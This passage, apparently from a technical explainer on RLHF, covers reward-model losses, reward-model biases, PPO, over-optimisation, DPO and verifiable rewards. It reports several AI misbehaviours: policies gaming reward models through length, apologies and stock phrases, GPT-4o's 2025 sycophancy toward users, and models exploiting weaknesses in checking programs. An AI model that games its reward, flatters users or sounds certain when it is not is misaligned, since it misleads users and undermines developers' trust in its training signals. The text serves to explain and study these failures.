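L = −ln σ(r_c − r_r)

If the rater chose the answer that scored 1.2, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater chose the other answer, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Each update pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with equal force. That force is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

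| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores in the example would leave the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31. Raters never compare answers to different prompts, so the reward model could also score every answer to one prompt five points higher without changing the loss. A score of 1.2 by itself therefore does not show that an answer is good.

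The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and that their choices are noisy. If 60 raters in 100 prefer a list and 40 prefer a paragraph, the loss is lowest when the list's score is 0.41 higher than the paragraph's. Training that maximises the score will then favour lists for everybody, including those who prefer paragraphs.

### Adding a scoring output to a language model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Developers replace the layer that computes the token scores with one that has a single output:

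r = w · h + b

Here h is a list of several thousand numbers representing the network's internal state at the last token of the answer, and w and b are weights learned in training. The last token is the natural choice because the network processes text from left to right and has not processed the whole answer until that point. For each comparison, the program runs the network on the prompt with the chosen answer and again with the rejected one, computes the loss from the two scores, and adjusts the weights. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

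The reward model can be smaller than the model it helps to train. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for all sizes of InstructGPT because it saved computation and because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

The reward model gives the whole answer a single score and does not show how much each sentence contributed. Any property that helps predict raters' choices can raise the score, even if it has little to do with quality.

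### Length

Length was the first such property that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three data sets and used these reward models for reinforcement learning on language models with 7 billion parameters. The preferences came from human raters (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical question site (Stack), and a language model prompted for better and worse answers (RLCD).

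| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs that the reward model orders correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

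The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Training seems to have magnified the raters' slight preference for longer answers. On most pairs, the reward model's two scores stayed close together throughout training. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, including on many pairs where the raters had preferred the shorter answer.

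To estimate how much length contributed to the result, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT model in 56% of WebGPT cases, compared with 58% for the ordinary reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results, because on WebGPT picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text and won only 48% of the time.

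### Headings, lists and bold text

Raters also respond to layout. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for what distinguishes winning answers from losing ones, without deciding in advance which features to test. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant and leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer.

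Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in the data. The refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, and voters chose the unsafe alternative.

Other preferences varied with the raters. Reddit users favored jokes and informality, while raters in PRISM, a data set of conversations about contested values, disliked them. Raters in almost every data set preferred structured layout, though individuals differed. In a data set called Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each answer one score for everyone will override this minority's preference.

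A reward model can learn a preference for a feature only from comparisons in which the two answers differ in that feature. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the answers differed in their use of bold or italics in 60% of comparisons from arena votes but in only 2% of those from PRISM.

Lists may be more common in better answers, so these vote patterns do not prove that layout itself wins votes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing answers with versions that a language model had rewritten to exaggerate one feature, such as list layout, while keeping the content the same. Preference models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, so the models had learned a human taste for lists.

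By contrast, reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Across all five features tested, which also included length and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), they disagreed in 39.4% of pairs. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, with a correlation of −0.12 between feature and choice, compared with +0.36 for the reward models.

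Replacing human raters with language models changes these biases without removing them. Commercial chat models used as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Human raters also prefer typical wording, which contributes to the loss of variety in chat models' answers.

### Biases in recent reward models

Newer reward models often have a different length bias from the ones Singhal and colleagues trained. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of current rankings. For school mathematics problems, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer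 models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards long answers, penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. This bias is the opposite of InstructGPT's excessive hedging, and it could teach a chat model to sound certain when it is not.

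Fein and colleagues then tested reward models for sycophancy, using only questions for which a model gave the correct answer the highest score. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with it above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem for prompts that contain misconceptions. For a significant share of these prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to 64 answers that agreed with the user than to 64 that corrected the error.

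Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more predictable each answer was to one language model than to a panel of others. This difference correlated positively with reward for some language models and negatively for others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A chat model can therefore gain or lose reward because its prose resembles a particular language model's. Some detectors of machine-generated text use reward-model scores.

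### Attempts at correction

The most direct remedy is to change the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where answers after reinforcement learning were shorter than the SFT model's, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length dropped only from 0.67 to 0.62.

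Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated bias. The reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for list layout and sycophancy, where the models had been no more biased than people and the extra training overcorrected them.

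Movva and colleagues found the LMArena comparisons in which refusals had lost most clearly and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the edited votes chose the safe answer in 46.2% of test cases, up from 8.9%; guessing would give 25%. Its results on other tests hardly changed. The swap relies on the developers' judgment that the voters were wrong, so it replaces the voters' preference with the developers'.

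A correction can also act inside a finished reward model. Since the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, removing one direction from h removes that direction's contribution to the score. Fein and colleagues found such a direction for length by averaging h over long correct answers, averaging it over short correct answers and taking the difference. They scaled this difference to length 1 to get p, and then replaced h with

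h′ = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the length bias, and the same method worked for expressions of doubt. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The method failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to favor responses that agreed with users who were right.

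Some researchers build the reward from named criteria with numerical weights, which makes a bias visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits such weights to preferences from Google's Gemma model, which judged answers using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was still positive. The researchers therefore also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviour could not have a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

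A correction that succeeds on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training, because training shifts the model towards new answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise describes high accuracy on its benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter chat model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for every token. At the highest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. Leaving out hedges is one way to shorten an answer, and reward models already favour confident wording.

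Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none gave enough evidence to show it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Thirteen did not measure whether answers improved after training or selection with the corrected reward. Twelve reported an improvement but did not track the other biases, and in the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting. They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has worked, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers.

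## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

A reward model lets developers train on far more answers than people could judge. They start from the SFT model, have it answer thousands of prompts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. Here the action is writing an answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, their term for a rule that chooses actions.

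### The objective

The reward model learned from comparisons of ordinary answers, so its scores are less reliable for text unlike those answers. A policy trained on the score alone can drift into such text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the policy π should maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E stands for the average over prompts and sampled answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model. D is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model:

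D(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)]

The probability of an answer, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer contributes ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the average.

The number β is the penalty for each nat of divergence. With β = 0.1, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

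### One training step

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had tested the algorithm on simulated robots and video games. For language models, PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will receive.

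A training step begins with sampling an answer from the policy. Given the prompt "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?", the policy might write "Certainly! The sun." The reward model then scores the finished answer, say at 1.2, so a person doesn't have to. Because the policy wrote the answer itself, training acts on its current behavior, including faults it has only just acquired.

Next, the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Suppose the policy gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.40, the reference model gives it 0.01, and the two models assign the same probability to every later token. The log ratio is ln(0.40/0.01) = 3.69, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.37 and the remaining reward is 0.83. Because the penalty grows as the policy uses an opening more often, it keeps a slightly favored opening from starting every answer.

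The program then estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. If the value model predicted 0.50 before the first token, the simplest estimate for "Certainly" is 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33. The penalty applies only to the opening, so the reward remaining after it is the full 1.2. If the value model predicted 1.15 just before "sun", the advantage of "sun" is 1.2 − 1.15 = 0.05. In practice, PPO often blends the actual outcome with the value model's later predictions to reduce noise.

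If training did not subtract the value model's prediction from each answer's score, it would make every sampled answer more likely, good or bad, whenever all the answers to a prompt had positive scores. When the value model is accurate, the subtraction also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt.

Finally, the program changes the policy's weights to increase this quantity for each token:

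min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, a common value, the quantity for "Certainly" grows until the token's probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.48, then stays flat. For a token with a negative advantage, the gain stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a probability has moved the wrong way, for instance because of an update for another token, the minimum is the unclipped value, so training can undo the whole error.

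Clipping prevents damage from reusing samples. The program updates the policy several times on each batch of answers, which become less representative of what the policy would now write as it changes. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, worse than a random policy.

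The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the penalty in the objective limits its total distance from the frozen reference model. Without that penalty, many small steps could still take the policy far from the reference model.

Training InstructGPT with PPO lowered its scores on some public language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in next-token updates on pretraining text. This greatly reduced the declines without making the answers less popular with the contractors.

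PPO takes a lot of compute because the value model is itself a large language model. Lambert describes simpler algorithms that sample several answers to each prompt and use the average score of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Every token in an answer then gets the same advantage, so "Certainly" and "sun" would get equal credit.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

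π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with π_ref:

J(π) = E[β ln π*(y) − β ln π(y)] + β ln Z = β ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself. (DPO, the method without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.)

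Suppose the reference model can give three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.25, the exponents are 0, 4 and 8.

| | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
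| Answer A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.972 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

With β = 1, the entropy hardly changes, because probability moves from the most common answer to the rarest one and ends up about as spread out as before. Reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily reduce variety. But with β = 0.25, the policy gives answer C 97% of the time, and almost all the variety is gone.

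The formula also explains how a rare phrase can become common. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and this opening adds 0.5 to the score of any answer. With β = 0.1, the odds of the opening rise by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and the best policy uses it in 60% of answers. With β = 0.05, the share is 99.6%.

Training with PPO only approximates this solution. If the policy practically never samples an answer, that answer's score cannot raise its probability, however good the answer is.

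### How the aim differs from pretraining

Pretraining and SFT train a model to match the frequencies in a collection of text. The RLHF objective instead rewards high-scoring answers. Only its KL penalty encourages variety, by keeping the model's distribution of answers close to the reference model's.

Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer lists, so that a list scores 0.41 higher than a paragraph, and the reference model writes each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy writes lists 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives 0.05 as the fixed value of β in one current open training program. If the scores aren't rescaled, that value makes the odds of a list 1.5²⁰ to 1, and the best policy writes lists more than 99.9% of the time.

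The two methods minimise KL divergence in opposite directions, which is another way to describe the difference. SFT minimises the divergence of the data from the model, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the data contain, so the model has to cover everything. Reinforcement learning with the penalty minimises the divergence of the model from π*, which rises little when the model leaves things out. A policy that dropped half of the reference model's answers, measured by probability, and kept the relative probabilities of the rest would have a divergence from the reference model of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With β = 0.05, a gain of 0.035 in average reward would offset the penalty.

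A narrower range of answers does not mean that the model has changed more overall. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on a visual navigation task with directions such as "north" and then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%. This is probably because in reinforcement learning the model learns from text it already tends to write, so it stays close to the starting model.

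### Over-optimisation

Training is meant to raise the reward model's score, but the score is only an estimate of what people want. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stops improving and then falls. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can also get high scores on new prompts, but the scores no longer track quality.

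*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows the mechanism. A model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third, bad answer 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. If only the bad answer has the feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the best policy gives these results:

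| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the policy mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Later it replaces good answers with bad ones that the reward model scores even higher, so the average reward rises throughout. Testing the reward model on typical answers would hardly reveal this flaw, because the bad answers are rare at the start.

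The same thing happens in real training runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. Lambert lists other signs from early chat models, including stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedging, and in one case the word "Javascript" repeated over and over.

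### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

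They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. The selected answers' distribution diverges from the original model's by ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b that depend on the reward model, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

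Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods.

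Random error in the scores can explain part of the result. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, selecting for high scores also favours answers whose noise happened to raise their score. When quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. But if noise were the only problem, quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy moving to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, without this holding for answers five times as long.

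Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly did better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, so policy size mattered less than one might expect.

At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty's effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

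An imperfect reward doesn't always cause this fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm. The fall depends on whether the errors favour answers that optimisation can reach.

Human preference data provides similar evidence. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model with 52 billion parameters on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Real quality may have stopped improving earlier, because two reward models trained on similar data can share errors.

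Gao and colleagues' experiment also leaves out rater error, because it treats the gold model's labels as correct. Real raters can prefer answers that are bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one widely reported conversation, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." In response to the model's behavior, OpenAI changed its system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

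In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

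OpenAI's usual tests had not detected the problem. The new model did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

The account is only an early assessment by the company responsible, and it describes several changes that acted together, so it does not establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The case also differs from Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which researchers optimised a policy increasingly hard against one fixed reward, whereas OpenAI changed the reward itself. But in both cases the measures improved while the behaviour got worse. The user trial could not expose this failure because it relied on the same kind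 of approval as the new reward.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers can limit how far the policy moves. The first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each step, by at most 2%, to stay near it. Later projects mostly used a small fixed β. Either way, developers have to decide how much divergence is safe, which depends on the quality of the reward model.

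Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connected that limit to the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√( min{ ln M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the data 500-fold adds only ln 500, or about 6 nats, to the useful divergence.

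They tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimised with best-of-n sampling and with the exp(reward/β) formula, which they applied to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The peak improvement was roughly proportional to the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, though for the smallest reward model ln M fitted about as well. Taken literally, the square-root formula means that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. They did not test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

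Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes may be more effective, because the reward model then learns from the answers the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b·d·ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes an alternative that uses fewer resources, in which the reward model is updated during training using the policy's internal states.

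Other methods allow for errors in the reward model. Developers can combine several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree, but this does not help if all of them learned the same preference for long or flattering answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward as uncertain and takes into account other rewards close to the learned one. Developers still have to choose how large an error to allow for.

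Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mainly changed how it decides whether to release a model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. These checks can catch only problems that someone tests for or notices.

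Developers can avoid learned rewards where a program can check the answer. Lambert considers rewards from such programs much less prone to over-optimisation, and several recent recipes that use them, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty. When he and his colleagues trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Models trained this way can still exploit weaknesses in the checking program instead of solving the task. Programs also can't check the quality of some kinds of writing, such as a letter of condolence.

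## Later methods and a complete training recipe

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps: SFT on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, and PPO. Most developers still start with SFT. Later methods remove the need for the separate reward model, the human raters or PPO's value model, and many recipes now combine several of these methods.

### Direct preference optimization

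Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for the best RLHF policy in reverse. Solved for the reward, it gives the reward function under which a policy π would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Every language model therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that it favours more than the reference model does. Computing this reward in full is impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Writing y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the difference is

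m = β ln [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β ln [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)]

and the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is the surprise at the rater's choice:

L = −ln σ(m)

This is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. Training needs only the policy, the frozen reference model and a fixed set of comparisons. It doesn't sample any new answers.

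Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Both pushes have the same weight, β(1 − σ(m)), which shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

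The loss depends only on how far the two probabilities have moved relative to each other. With β = 0.1:

| Probability of chosen answer | Probability of rejected answer | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 0 | 0.69 |
| doubled | halved | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| halved | divided by 8 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

In the last row both answers have become less likely, yet the loss has fallen as much as in the row above. The probability has moved to other answers, which may not be in the training data.

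### When both answers lose probability

This happens often in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and produced it by training models with DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-word answer. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

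The cause is how a model scores words. Each word has a list of numbers, and its score depends on how well that list matches the network's internal state. A DPO update moves the internal state towards the list for the chosen word and away from the list for the rejected one. If the two lists are similar, most of this movement cancels out. The remaining movement follows the difference between them, and a third word's list may match that difference better than the chosen word's list does.

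The same problem occurs with longer answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a chat version of Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the preference pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) points out that the usual way of generating preference data tends to produce such pairs.

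DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO scores what the model currently writes. For this reason, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO in its preference stage.

### AI feedback and written principles

Developers can also replace the raters. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage, both guided by a short list of principles.

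In the supervised stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Its probabilities for the two options serve as labels for training a reward model. If it gives answer A a probability of 0.8, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher than B. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. In Anthropic's original version, AI judgements covered harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

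People still choose the principles, but a model applies them to each answer. The model's biases, including the preference for sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, therefore enter the training data.

A rubric is a more specific kind of written guidance, with separate criteria for each prompt. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer advises calling an ambulance. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method for generating rubrics automatically and using them as rewards. Qwen3.5-9B was trained this way on 1,204 health questions, with a small Gemini model checking each answer against the generated criteria. On 500 other questions, graded with expert-written rubrics, it did better at every checkpoint than a model trained on rubrics from a competing method. The same Gemini model graded the answers in training and in the test, so part of the improvement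 may reflect that grader's biases.

### Training on a described character

Written principles can also describe the character a model should have. In 2024, Anthropic explained how it had used a variant of Constitutional AI to train Claude's character. Staff wrote a list of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude generated user messages to which a trait was relevant, wrote several answers to each, guided by the traits, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic then trained a preference model on these rankings. People did not rate the answers, though researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

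A developer can get a similar effect by describing the character in the system prompt, but a model that has had character training behaves this way without the description. Character training favours one consistent personality across all answers, while ordinary preference training favours whatever raters like in each answer. This consistency probably makes a model's voice easier to recognise.

### Verifiable rewards

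In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing a final number with the correct one or running the model's code on a set of tests. The program typically returns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward usually depends only on the result, so the model can write any reasoning that leads to the right answer.

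Many RLVR recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Instead of using a value model as PPO does, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, is also 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the program updates the policy with the same clipping as in PPO.

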